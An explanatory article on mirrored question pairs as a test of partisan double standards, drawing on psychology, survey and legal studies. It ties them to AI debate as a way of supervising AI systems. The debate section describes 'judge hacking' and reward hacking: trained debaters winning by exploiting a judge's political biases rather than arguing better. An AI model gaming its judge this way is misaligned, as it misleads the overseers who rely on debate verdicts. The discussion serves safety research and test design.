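# Mirrored questions as a test of partisan double standards in judging arguments

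## What a mirrored question is and why AI debate raises the issue

A mirrored question tests whether someone judges political opponents by the same standard as political allies. A researcher writes a question about a conflict, writes a second version that swaps the two sides and changes as little else as possible, and compares the answers. Psychologists developed the approach on human subjects. It now also matters for artificial intelligence because AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, depends on the verdict of a judge who may have political sympathies.

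If protesters who oppose abortion sit down in front of a clinic, peacefully block its entrance, and refuse to leave, may the police remove them? What if the protesters oppose the military and block the entrance of a recruitment office instead, in equal numbers and just as peacefully? In American politics, the right usually supports the clinic protesters and the left supports the recruitment-office protesters, so the same lenient answer helps a different side in each case.

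Two questions form a mirrored pair if they are alike in structure and relevant facts but opposite political sides gain. Each question is called a version. The judge is whoever answers, whether a survey participant, a judge in a court, or a person or language model picking the winner of an AI debate. A verdict is congenial if it favours the judge's own political side and uncongenial if it goes against that side. Verdicts are matched when the judge decides both versions the same way. A mismatch is a double standard only if the judge treats the same act or argument differently because of whose side it serves, and no relevant difference between the cases justifies doing so.

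Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. The table lists them for a judge who opposes abortion and supports the armed forces. For a judge with the opposite views, the labels "own side" and "other side" swap.

| Clinic sit-in | Recruitment-office sit-in | Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May stay | May stay | Allow both | A rule that puts peaceful protest above access to a building |
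| Police may clear it | Police may clear it | Forbid both | A rule that puts access above protest |
| May stay | Police may clear it | Allow only one's own side | A double standard, unless the cases differ in some relevant way |
| Police may clear it | May stay | Allow only the other side | Overcorrection against one's own side, or a relevant difference |

Matching verdicts are evidence that the judge's decision did not depend on which side was involved, but not that the judge's rule is a good one. A judge who would let the police beat both groups of protesters would also give matching verdicts.

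A judge who allows only the clinic sit-in may reply that the clinic protesters are trying to save lives, so theirs is not the same act. An opponent of war can say the same of the protesters at the recruitment office. Much of the argument over any political pair is about whether the justice of the cause counts as a relevant difference. It may well count in private moral judgement, since many people excuse more in a good cause, but it is much harder to defend as a ground for police action. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), which the Cultural Cognition Project excerpts, the law professor Dan Kahan and four colleagues argued that the free speech, equal protection and due process clauses of the US Constitution all bar the state from privileging one point of view. The wording "may the police clear them" therefore matters, because it makes the question about a rule that binds a public authority, which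 a judge can answer without admiring either group.

The reverse pattern, allowing only the other side, can come from a judge who tries too hard to seem fair. It can also come from a relevant difference between the two cases. A patient may need treatment that day, while a would-be recruit can come back next week, and an opponent of abortion can accept this. If judges from both camps ruled against the protest at the clinic but allowed the one at the recruitment office, that difference would be a better explanation than their politics. Chance can also produce the pattern. A judge who tossed a coin for each question would produce each of the four patterns a quarter of the time and give unmatched verdicts half the time, so one person's answers to one pair of questions prove little.

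### Origins in a football study

A football game provided a well-known early demonstration that people see the same event differently depending on their side. In November 1951 Dartmouth played undefeated Princeton in the last game of the season. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the game in the second quarter with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke a leg in the third. Officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, and the two student newspapers then gave incompatible accounts of who had played dirty.

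Two psychologists, one at each college, studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954). They first gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates a week after the match. Among the Princeton students, 86% said that Dartmouth had started the rough play. Among the Dartmouth students, 36% agreed and 53% blamed both teams. No Princeton student called the game clean and fair, and 93% called it rough and dirty. At Dartmouth, 42% chose "rough and dirty", and almost as many wrote in their own category, "rough and fair".

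Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 students at Dartmouth and 49 at Princeton, who marked every infraction they saw while they watched. The averages were as follows.

| Viewers | Infractions seen by Dartmouth's team | Infractions seen by Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The groups agreed almost exactly about Princeton's conduct and disagreed only about Dartmouth's. One Dartmouth alumnus who received a copy of the film could not find the fouls he had read about and wired the college to ask for the part he thought was missing. Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), a post by the Dartmouth library that holds the telegram, identifies him as Norris Williamson, class of 1926, and reports that a college officer apparently assured him the film was complete.

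Hastorf and Cantril concluded that the two groups had in effect experienced different games. Their data support only the narrower claim that the count of fouls depended on the viewer's college. The study had no independent count to show whether Dartmouth's students overlooked their own team's fouls or Princeton's students imagined some. The officials' penalties fit the Princeton view better, but penalty yards measure punishment, not the number of fouls. Simple loyalty does not easily explain why the Dartmouth students rated about half of their own team's infractions as flagrant, but only about a third of Princeton's. The Princeton students also saw the film about a month later than the Dartmouth students, so they had more time to absorb their campus's version of events.

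A mirrored pair is meant to remove this ambiguity about who is applying which standard. Hastorf and Cantril had different judges assess the same event. To mirror the game, they would have needed a second film in which Princeton and Dartmouth each played as the other had. Princeton students would have shown themselves to be strict referees if they marked nearly ten infractions against their own team in that film, and partisans if they marked four.

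Kahan and his colleagues built on the football study, replacing the game with a film of a political protest. Their argument also shows how a double standard can enter before anyone applies a rule. To decide whether police may break up a demonstration, a court has to settle whether the protesters meant to intimidate or only to persuade, and whether onlookers feared an assault or merely took offence. Two judges can sincerely hold the same principle and still reach opposite verdicts, because each sees the facts in a way that suits his or her side. The written sit-in pair states the facts in the question, so less of the disagreement can come from how people see them.

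### How AI debate works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two AI systems. Both receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

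Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports but can easily follow the exchange. Irving and colleagues rested their whole proposal on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

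On harder questions, the debaters divide a claim into smaller ones until they reach something a person can check. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example from social science. Suppose an assumption counts as sound if most of the relevant published papers support it, and one debater, Alice, says two thirds of them do. If most of them don't, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks one paper at random from the two thirds she relies on, he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of catching a false statement. A few such rounds will probably expose her without anyone having to read the whole literature.

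In AI debate, the judge's verdict is also used to train the debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop in which two systems debate, a human judges, and the systems receive rewards based on the verdict. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The judge can also be a language model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version run at Google DeepMind, in which one player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker language model then votes eight times on whether the solver wins. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

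Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that if features unrelated to correctness sway the verdict, training may reward debaters for exploiting those features. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this failure "judge hacking" and count a judge's prior beliefs among the things a debater could exploit. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If a judge has a double standard about sit-ins, a debater could earn rewards by siding with the protesters the judge favors, without making better arguments.

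Debate also offers a possible remedy, because a debater can point out a bias that might mislead the judge (Irving and Askell, 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*). In the sit-in case, a debater could ask the judge what the verdict would be at the recruitment office. Irving and Askell expect debate to act as an amplifier, so it could correct biased judges who are willing to adjust once someone shows them the bias, but could worsen the verdicts of judges who are glad to accept whatever reinforces it.

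### Questions without an answer key

Researchers who test AI debate usually pick questions whose answers they know, which lets them compare the judge's verdict with the truth. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with reference answers, and Liu and colleagues used detective stories with a known culprit. The sit-in at the clinic has no such reference answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Questions of political value are at the fuzzy end. People want methods like debate for these questions, among others. Kenton and colleagues name subjective value judgements and trade-offs as tasks with no correct labels to train on. Irving and Askell point out that developers who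 had another source of truth would train the system on it directly, but without one they cannot measure whether the debate reached the right answer.

Breaking a value question into parts helps only with the factual parts. A person can look up whether a paper supports a claim, or whether the clinic in the sit-in dispute has a second door. Once those facts are settled, the dispute may still come down to a choice between the protesters' freedom and the patients' access, which nobody can look up. The theory of debate mostly leaves this choice to the judge. Li and colleagues follow earlier theorists in treating human judgement as a black box, a function *O* that takes a question *u* and returns a single bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. The definition does not require *O* to return the same bit for a question and its mirror image.

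One way to define a correct answer is as the one the judge would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and a chance to correct any bias. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell use it as a possible definition of what an AI system should aim at, but they expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even after such reflection. Nobody can run this procedure on an actual person. The answers people give without it may contradict each other, and OpenAI's post *AI safety needs social scientists* warns that some of people's ethical beliefs turn out to be inconsistent when they think them over.

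An outsider can detect inconsistency, unlike error in general, without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a well-known hiring experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly giving each a name typical of either white Americans or African Americans. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which of those applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

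The same reasoning applies to the sit-ins. If the clinic case and the recruitment-office case are alike in every relevant respect, they have the same correct answer, and a judge who answers them differently has got exactly one wrong. An observer can know this without knowing which answer is wrong. Even if such questions have no correct answers, no rule that ignores the protesters' cause yields different verdicts in the two cases. Matched verdicts are less informative, because the judge may have got both cases right or both wrong.

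A researcher can also compare a judge with other judges, or with people who had longer to think. But these comparisons measure agreement, and a panel drawn from one political camp can agree on a double standard. A mirrored pair can expose a double standard that the whole panel shares, provided that the two cases are alike. Few people dispute that two résumés are alike when only the name differs. A patient's need for treatment is one reason to doubt that a case about a clinic is like a case about a recruitment office.

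## Writing two versions that differ only in whose side gains

The sit-in pair is open to this doubt because it changes the building as well as the protesters. A writer can avoid such slips by starting from the rule under test rather than from two similar news stories. Suppose the rule is that police may clear a peaceful sit-in only if it keeps people from something they urgently need. The relevant facts are then whether the protest is peaceful, how completely it blocks the door, whether the building has another entrance, what visitors come for and how long they can wait, but not what the protesters believe. The writer keeps the relevant facts the same in both versions and only then decides which side is protesting in each.

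For the sit-ins, this means using the same building in both versions. Thirty people could block the door of a passport office, demanding a ban on abortion in one version and that it stay legal in the other. The visitors then have the same errands and can wait equally long. The scene is less natural than the original, so both versions need to give the same reason for the choice of building, perhaps that it is the only federal office in town.

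The last step is a pretest, a trial run on people who will not take part in the study itself. It can show whether readers find both versions equally clear, whether they notice which side gains, and whether people disagree about the act at all. To test for such disagreement, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025), in *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, asked 60 people in Britain and the United States to name things a group might do to advance its interests. They added acts from the research literature to make a list of 72, and a further sample of 143 people rated 20 acts each. Everyone who rated signing a petition thought it at least sometimes acceptable, compared with 42% for occupying a building, 23% for disrupting traffic and 2% for threatening to attack the public. Reimer and colleagues kept 25 acts for their experiments, favoring controversial ones.

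The statistical model they used shows why controversial acts are more useful. It comes from item response theory, a set of methods common in educational testing, and gives the probability that a judge will call an act acceptable:

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ + β)))

Here θ is how accepting the judge is of protest in general, β is how acceptable the act is, and α is how sharply the act separates lenient judges from strict ones. If α is 1 and a judge's θ rises from 0 to 0.5 when his own side is protesting, the chance that he says yes to an act in the middle of the range (β = 0) rises from 50% to 62%. For an act that nearly everyone accepts (β = 4), it rises only from 98.2% to 98.9%. A researcher who asked about petitions would therefore almost certainly miss a double standard that a question about sit-ins could reveal.

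### Swapping the group, the cause or the conclusion

A writer who swaps the group keeps the cause and changes who is acting. In one experiment, Reimer and colleagues told British participants about a fictitious bill that would let companies dismiss employees with little notice and no reason. Half the participants read that it would mostly affect people in working-class jobs, and half that it would mostly affect people in professional jobs. The descriptions of the bill and the unions' objections were otherwise almost identical. All participants then judged whether it was acceptable for the people affected to use each of the 25 acts against the bill. A party-political equivalent would describe a governor who redraws electoral districts to protect his party's majority, with only the party changed between versions.

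Two versions can also describe the same people and change only their cause. Reimer and colleagues did this in two further experiments, with protests for and against defunding the police and for and against restricting abortion. They also varied the protesters' race in one experiment and their gender in the other, so they could examine loyalty to a group separately from agreement with a cause. The two are rarely so easy to separate in real movements, because people who share a cause usually also see themselves as a political camp. Film works as well as text for this kind of swap. Kahan and his colleagues showed everyone the same film of a protest and changed only what they told viewers about its target.

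Swapping the conclusion means keeping the evidence the same but having it support the other side. Crawford, Jussim and colleagues (2013), in *Right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation differentially predict biased evaluations*, had people evaluate media articles on same-sex relationships and affirmative action, and reversed the conclusion for some readers. A simple example would be a study of twenty towns that tightened their gun laws and twenty that did not. In one version crime falls faster in the first group, and in the other it falls faster in the second, while the sampling, the measurements and the size of the difference stay the same. The judge rates how well the researchers did their work. If a study's soundness depends on its method, both versions deserve the same rating, although a reader with good grounds for expecting one result may reasonably be more suspicious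 of the other. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, designed an experimental setup to handle this complication.

What is swapped between the two versions determines which bias a difference in verdicts could reveal. A person judging arguments may not care which party redraws the districts, yet still mark down any study that contradicts his views on guns.

### Repairing a free-speech pair

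Suppose a writer wants to test the rule that a public university may not cancel a talk because opponents threaten to disrupt it, provided the police can keep people safe. American lawyers call giving in to such threats a heckler's veto. The writer's first draft has these two versions.

> The College Republicans at Berkeley have invited a provocateur to rant against immigration. A brawl at his last talk put two students in hospital. May the university cancel the event?

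> The Open Door Circle at a public university has invited an activist to make the case for immigration. Some students say they will boo. May the university cancel the event?

A judge who would cancel only the first event may be applying a double standard, or he may think that a university should act when students end up in hospital but ignore booing. The writer has to put the same incident into both versions and say who started it. If the text mentions only a brawl, readers on each side can assume that the other side threw the first punch, and so judge different events.

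Two versions can accidentally differ in how much harm they involve, even when neither describes violence. The blog Data Colada found an example in a set of scenarios about how people judge experiments. In some versions, a director had only one safety measure available. In another, he had two and ran an experiment to compare them. His decision could cause deaths only in that version, and for a benefit as trivial as saving the cost of some posters. Readers who disapproved of the comparison might have been objecting to the deaths rather than to experiments. Data Colada suggested that the director know about both measures in every version and simply adopt one in the versions without a comparison.

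The groups in the draft also differ in how well known they are. Many American readers already have impressions of the College Republicans, while nobody has heard of the Open Door Circle. The writer could use the College Democrats as the counterpart, but the verdicts would then partly reflect the two organisations' reputations. Using two invented, unnamed groups avoids this problem. However, readers may care less about groups they have never heard of, so a small effect with invented groups does not rule out a larger one with real groups.

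Describing someone as a "provocateur" who "rants" rather than an "activist" who "makes the case" turns readers against them before the question begins, so both versions should use the same noun and verb. Names for political positions need the same care, since "anti-immigration" describes one side as opposing a policy, while "pro-immigrant" describes the other as supporting people.

Finally, mentioning Berkeley can remind readers of February 2017, when the university called off a talk by the right-wing commentator Milo Yiannopoulos after masked protesters started fires on campus. Readers who remember that night may answer a question about him or the fires instead of the one they were asked. Removing the place name helps, but a distinctive detail can still bring the event to mind, so the writer should ask pretest readers whether the text reminded them of anything in the news.

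After these repairs, one version reads as follows.

> A student group at a public university wants the country to admit fewer immigrants. It has booked a hall under the rules that apply to all student groups and invited a speaker who shares its view. The speaker has never called for violence. At the speaker's last talk, opponents started a fight that left two students bruised. Some students say they will disrupt this talk too. The campus police say they can keep everyone safe. May the university cancel the talk?

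The other version has "more" in place of "fewer". Readers in the pretest can guess each group's politics, which shows whether the swap has worked. They can also rate how much harm each talk would do. The harm ratings may still differ in a way that no choice of wording can remove. An immigrant student may feel that a talk in favour of admitting fewer immigrants is about her, and the opposite talk may not be about anyone in the hall in that way.

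### Premises that only one side rejects

The repaired pair also assumes that a university might properly cancel a talk. Suppose people on the right reject this no matter who is speaking, while people on the left accept it for talks they consider harmful. The right would answer no to both versions, but the left might answer no to one and yes to the other, and so be the only side to look biased. A question about a practice that only the left rejects could make only the right look biased.

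The psychologist Jarret Crawford built a theory on this asymmetry. He recalls in *Everyone is biased*, published in In-Mind, that he started from Bob Altemeyer's work on right-wing authoritarianism, a disposition that combines strict traditional morality, submission to established authority and aggression on its behalf. Altemeyer asked people about mandatory prayer in schools. Those who scored high on the trait supported Christian prayer more than Muslim prayer. Those who scored low, who are typically liberal, opposed both equally and so looked more principled. Crawford suspected that they were objecting to compulsion, so their answers didn't reveal their feelings about the two religions. When he asked instead about setting aside space for voluntary prayer, the pattern changed.

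| Question | High in right-wing authoritarianism | Low in right-wing authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory school prayer | Favour Christian over Muslim prayer | Oppose both equally |
| Space for voluntary prayer | Favour Christian over Muslim prayer | Favour Muslim over Christian prayer |

Crawford (2008) presented an early form of the theory in a doctoral dissertation, *The (not so) elusive liberal bias in social cognition*, arguing that earlier studies had given liberals circumstances they objected to and conservatives circumstances they accepted. This difference might explain why psychologists had found more bias among conservatives.

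Four years later, Crawford (2012) gave the theory its present name in *The ideologically objectionable premise model*. The model predicts that people will favour their own side only when they do not find the premise of the question objectionable. Depending on the premise, bias should therefore appear on both sides, only on the right or only on the left. Crawford tested these three patterns in two studies, placing people politically with one scale for right-wing authoritarianism and another for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups standing above others. All three patterns appeared on the authoritarianism scale and two on the dominance scale.

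These results are a good reason not to compare the two camps' bias using a single pair of questions. People who oppose compulsory prayer for every religion are applying a rule consistently when they give equal answers about mandatory prayer, but those answers are not evidence of what they would do where the rule leaves them free to choose.

The model is less helpful when it is unclear which part of a question is the premise. In *Predicting Political Biases Against the Occupy Wall Street and Tea Party Movements*, Crawford and Xhambazi (2015) described demonstrators from the left-wing Occupy Wall Street and the right-wing Tea Party as behaving either threateningly or reassuringly. People low in authoritarianism were more biased against the Tea Party under both descriptions. People high in it were more biased against Occupy Wall Street only under the threatening description, which Crawford and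 Xhambazi class as the objectionable one. In the prayer case, by contrast, bias disappeared when people objected to the premise.

The two results are consistent if the premise that matters is the restriction on the demonstrators, not their conduct. Someone who values order may oppose restricting any well-behaved protest, and so treat both movements alike, but consider restrictions on a threatening one debatable. But if researchers can decide afterwards what the premise was, they can fit the model to almost any result. The writer of a pair should therefore pretest the premise by asking people from each camp about the practice without naming a group. If nearly everyone in one camp rejects cancelling talks, the pair can test only the other camp, and the writer needs a companion pair about a practice the first camp accepts, perhaps the university paying for extra guards.

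### When the cases may differ morally

Careful drafting cannot resolve the objection that the swapped feature ought to matter, as in the immigrant student's complaint. Political opponents are seldom equally powerful. A group with money and friends in government can get its way without blocking anybody's door, while a weak group may have few other ways to make itself heard. On this view, a judge who gives the weaker group more latitude is responding to a real difference between the cases.

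Reimer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in social psychology, distinguish protests that challenge an unequal social system from protests that defend it. Swapping the cause will often turn one into the other. A progressive may think that disruption is easier to justify against an unjust arrangement than in its defence. A conservative may reply that people who want to overturn settled law should have to persuade a majority first. Both give reasons, and each person's reason favours their own side.

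Sometimes the pattern of answers makes one explanation more likely. In Reimer and colleagues' experiment on the dismissal bill, both working-class and professional participants found the protest acts slightly less acceptable when professionals would be using them. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, with an uncertainty interval that reached zero, and neither group favoured its own. A shared view about who needs to protest would explain this better than loyalty. The voluntary-prayer result is harder to interpret. Crawford takes the preference for Muslim prayer space as bias, but the participants who showed it may have thought that a religious minority needed a room more.

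R. M. Hare gave a well-known philosophical defence of the opposing demand, to treat like cases alike. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of every act with the same general features, whoever is involved. In one of his examples, which is close to a mirrored pair, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to have A locked up, he must accept that C ought to have B locked up, unless he can find a difference other than the fact that he is B.

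Hare's requirement lets a judge consider power or the justice of a cause. It rules out reasons that depend on a proper name or on the words "my side", and it obliges the judge to apply any reason he gives to every case where it holds. A judge who excuses a group because it is weaker must therefore also excuse a weaker group he dislikes. The writer can test the objection by writing another pair in which the judge's own side is the stronger one. If the judge no longer sympathizes with the weaker group there, its weakness was probably not his reason in the first pair.

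The American law professor Herbert Wechsler made a similar demand of courts. In *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, Wechsler (1959) argued that judges must test any principle on other cases, "preferably those involving an opposing interest". He put several such cases to his audience. The Smith Act made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and prosecutors used it against Communists. Wechsler asked whether people who thought the Act violated free speech would also protect racial agitators. Others saw no point in distinguishing between teaching a doctrine and inciting people to break the law when the speakers were Communists. He asked whether they would still see none when the speakers urged resistance to court rulings on racial equality.

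Wechsler also defended Benjamin Curtis against a charge of inconsistency. As a Supreme Court justice, Curtis dissented from the 1857 Dred Scott decision that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. In 1862 he argued that Lincoln's proclamation freeing slaves in the rebel states was unconstitutional, and the records of his Harvard class noted that this seemed to contradict his dissent. Wechsler pointed out, with some irony, that the contradiction is obvious only if the sole question is whether Curtis helped or hindered the slaves. The dissent concerned citizenship and Congress's power over territories, while the later argument concerned the president's power inside states.

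Wechsler then had trouble applying his own principle to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. According to the reference entry *Neutral Principles*, he favoured the result but could not find a neutral principle to support it, because he saw the case as a conflict over freedom of association between people who wanted to share a school and people who did not. Critics answered that the two wishes were not alike, because segregation existed to keep Black people in an inferior position. *Neutral Principles in the 1950's*, an essay on the intellectual setting of the lecture, traces Wechsler's difficulty to a sharp line that mainstream intellectuals of the time drew between disputed values and supposedly undisputed questions of framework. Similarly, the two versions of a mirrored pair can match on every fact the writer listed and still differ on the most important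 one, because the writer left it off the list.

According to the moral particularist Jonathan Dancy, nobody could complete such a list. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argued that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Someone who borrows a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Similarly, the facts in the two campus talks could be identical and still carry different moral weight.

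If particularism is right, different verdicts on the two versions are weaker evidence of a double standard, but the judge should still be able to explain them. Particularists generally accept that two cases cannot deserve different verdicts unless they differ in some other way, so it is fair to ask what the difference is. Particularism also suits public authorities badly, because students who want to book a hall need to know beforehand what the university will allow, and an administrator who judges each talk afresh has many chances to favour one side without noticing.

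### Asking beforehand what should count

Once people know which side a difference would help, they have a motive to find it relevant or irrelevant. A researcher can address this by first asking in general terms whether the difference matters. For example, when a university decides whether to cancel a talk, should it matter how powerful the speaker's group is, or whether the speaker wants to change the law or keep it? Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked such a question about the victims in moral dilemmas before swapping the victims' names, and 87% of their respondents said that race should not count.

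If nearly all respondents in both camps say a feature should not count, but verdicts still change with it along party lines, the judges are failing to meet a standard they endorse. This is a stronger finding than failure to meet a standard set by the researcher. If most respondents say the feature should count, the researcher has to hold it fixed and swap something else. If the camps disagree, the researcher can separately analyse the judges who said it should not count, provided each judge answered the question individually.

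Asking the judges themselves whether power is relevant can distort their later answers, because a judge who has just said it is irrelevant may take care to ignore it in the next question. Asking a separate sample avoids this problem but shows only what similar people think, and an individual judge may sincerely disagree with the majority.

Agreement on the principle can also hide a disagreement about the facts. Both camps may say the weaker group deserves more latitude, while each believes it is the weaker one. So the researcher should also ask which group has more power.

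## Showing both versions to one judge or to separate judges

In a same-judge (within-subjects) design, everyone answers both versions of a mirrored pair, so one version can influence the answer to the other. A judge who has just let a university cancel a talk that argued for admitting fewer immigrants will have that answer fresh in mind when reading about a talk that argued for admitting more. A separate-judge (between-subjects) design avoids this by showing each person one version, picked at random, and comparing the two groups. The choice of design can determine whether a study finds a double standard.

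### Reporters and campaign donations

*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic example, an experiment from 1948. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries, and 37% said yes. Among other respondents, who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. The order of the questions therefore determined whether most respondents supported admitting Communist reporters.

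Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig later attributed such jumps to a norm of even-handedness, the feeling that one should treat rivals the same. People may not think of this norm when a question mentions only one rival. When the next question mentions the other, they notice that fairness is at stake and move their second answer closer to their first.

Schuman and Ludwig found the same thing in a 1947 Gallup poll about whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. Among people asked about unions first, 23% said yes for unions and 24% then said yes for businesses. Among people asked about businesses first, 13% said yes for businesses and 16% then said yes for unions. Judged by first answers alone, Americans favoured unions by ten points, but the people asked about unions first supported both at almost the same rate.

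Stark and colleagues argued that this effect occurs only when people accept the norm in principle, like one of the two parties better than the other, and do not think of the norm until the second question. Between 2013 and 2015 they repeated the donation questions in 11 samples from ten countries. Seven samples clearly preferred one of the donors. The table gives the size of that preference in each, in percentage points, with the original poll for comparison. The figures are calculated from the published percentages, and a negative number means that the usually less popular donor came out ahead.

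| Survey | Preferred donor | Gap in first answers | Gap in second answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | Unions | 9.9 | −7.3 | 1.3 |
| United States, 2014 | Unions | 6.4 | −5.3 | 0.6 |
| Canada | Unions | 6.6 | −4.7 | 1.0 |
| Netherlands | Unions | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | Unions | 8.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Denmark | Businesses | 13.1 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Taiwan | Businesses | 10.9 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
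| Iceland | Businesses | 4.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

A separate-judge design would find the gap in first answers. A same-judge design that gives half the respondents each order and uses all their answers would find the average in the last column. With that average, the preference for unions almost disappears in the United States and Canada, while most of the preference for businesses remains in Denmark. In the Netherlands, Britain, Denmark and Taiwan, the norm led people to extend permission to the other side more than to withdraw it from their own. They became more willing to let the less popular donor spend money but did not significantly reduce their support for the popular one.

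The theory failed only in Iceland. Icelanders preferred business donations, so asking about businesses first should have raised support for union donations. It did not, and asking about unions first raised support for business donations instead. The order made no difference in Germany, Norway and Sweden, which Stark and colleagues had predicted because people there did not significantly prefer either donor.

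A national average can hide individual preferences, however. If half of a country supported only union donations and the other half only business donations, the average gap would be zero and the order effects in the two camps would cancel out. A researcher using a mirrored pair therefore has to look at each camp separately. This was less important in 1948, when most Americans agreed about Communist countries.

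The third condition also remains uncertain. Schuman and Ludwig thought educated people might recall the norm unprompted and so show a smaller order effect, but neither they nor Stark and colleagues found a consistent difference by education. The effect on business donations was larger in individualist countries than in collectivist ones (a correlation of .82 across eight countries), although earlier work had suggested the norm was stronger in Asia.

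### Chip and Tyrone

Uhlmann and colleagues used both designs to study moral dilemmas. In a pretest, they asked 238 students in California which features of a victim ought to count. The students dismissed nationality as often as race, but only 38% dismissed age. Liberals and conservatives did not reliably differ on any of the features.

The first experiment gave 88 students a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which someone pushes a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half read that Tyrone Payton would be killed to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and the other half read that Chip Ellsworth III would be killed to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the act and also some general principles, such as whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. Liberals endorsed sacrificing Chip more than sacrificing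 Tyrone, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, while the more conservative students rated both about the same. Since the ratings included general principles, the liberals' stated principles differed between the two versions along with their verdicts on the act.

This pair swaps both the victim and the people he saves, so the students could have been responding to either. A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the name of a badly injured man thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. Liberals again preferred sacrificing Chip, but the preference was about half as strong. When the researchers asked the members of the public whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% said no.

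Conservatives showed the bias in an experiment about the war in Iraq, in which 144 students read about military leaders who ordered an attack knowing it would kill innocent civilians. In one version, American forces attacked insurgents and killed Iraqi civilians, and in the other, insurgents attacked American forces and killed American civilians. Conservatives were more accepting of the attack when the victims were Iraqi, while liberals showed no reliable difference. These versions are less closely matched than the lifeboat pair because they also differ in who attacks, and a reader may judge an army and an insurgency differently regardless of the victims' nationality.

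In a last experiment, meant to create the bias, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words or words about diversity, then read one of the Iraq versions. Patriotic words made them more accepting of the American attack but had no reliable effect on their judgements of the insurgents' attack. The result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .05), and experiments that use a few incidental words to change people's judgements have often failed to replicate.

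All these experiments used separate judges. Uhlmann and colleagues then gave both versions of the footbridge dilemma to the same 38 students, on separate pages and in random order, and told them not to turn back. The students' two scores correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 gave both versions the same score. Liberals who read about Tyrone first gave his sacrifice an average score of −0.45 in standard units, and then gave Chip's −0.51. Those who read about Chip first averaged 0.19 for both. Their politics apparently influenced their first answer, which then determined their second.

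On the second page, all 38 students wrote that race should not matter. Liberals who openly believed that the death of a Black man was worse could have said so there. Uhlmann and colleagues took the answers as evidence that their participants were not particularists like Dancy.

The study is very small, with about 19 students in each order and fewer liberals than that. The small sample does little to undermine the consistency of the answers, since a correlation of .98 in 38 people is very unlikely to come from a true value below about .96. It is a bigger problem for the finding of political bias in the first answer, and the published test of that bias looks too favourable. The test's 68 degrees of freedom are more than 38 people can provide but match 76 answers minus eight estimated quantities, so the analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence.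 Counting each student once would roughly halve the test statistic, from 4.8 to 2.4, and chance would produce a value that high about one time in eight.

### Speech cases and the limits of consistency

The same sequence appeared in judgements of free speech. Eftedal and Thomsen (2021), in *Motivated moral judgments about freedom of speech*, ran six studies of how people judge restrictions on speech. They used each participant's political alignment and social dominance orientation to predict whose speech the participant would defend. A corrigendum two years later added case descriptions missing from the original article.

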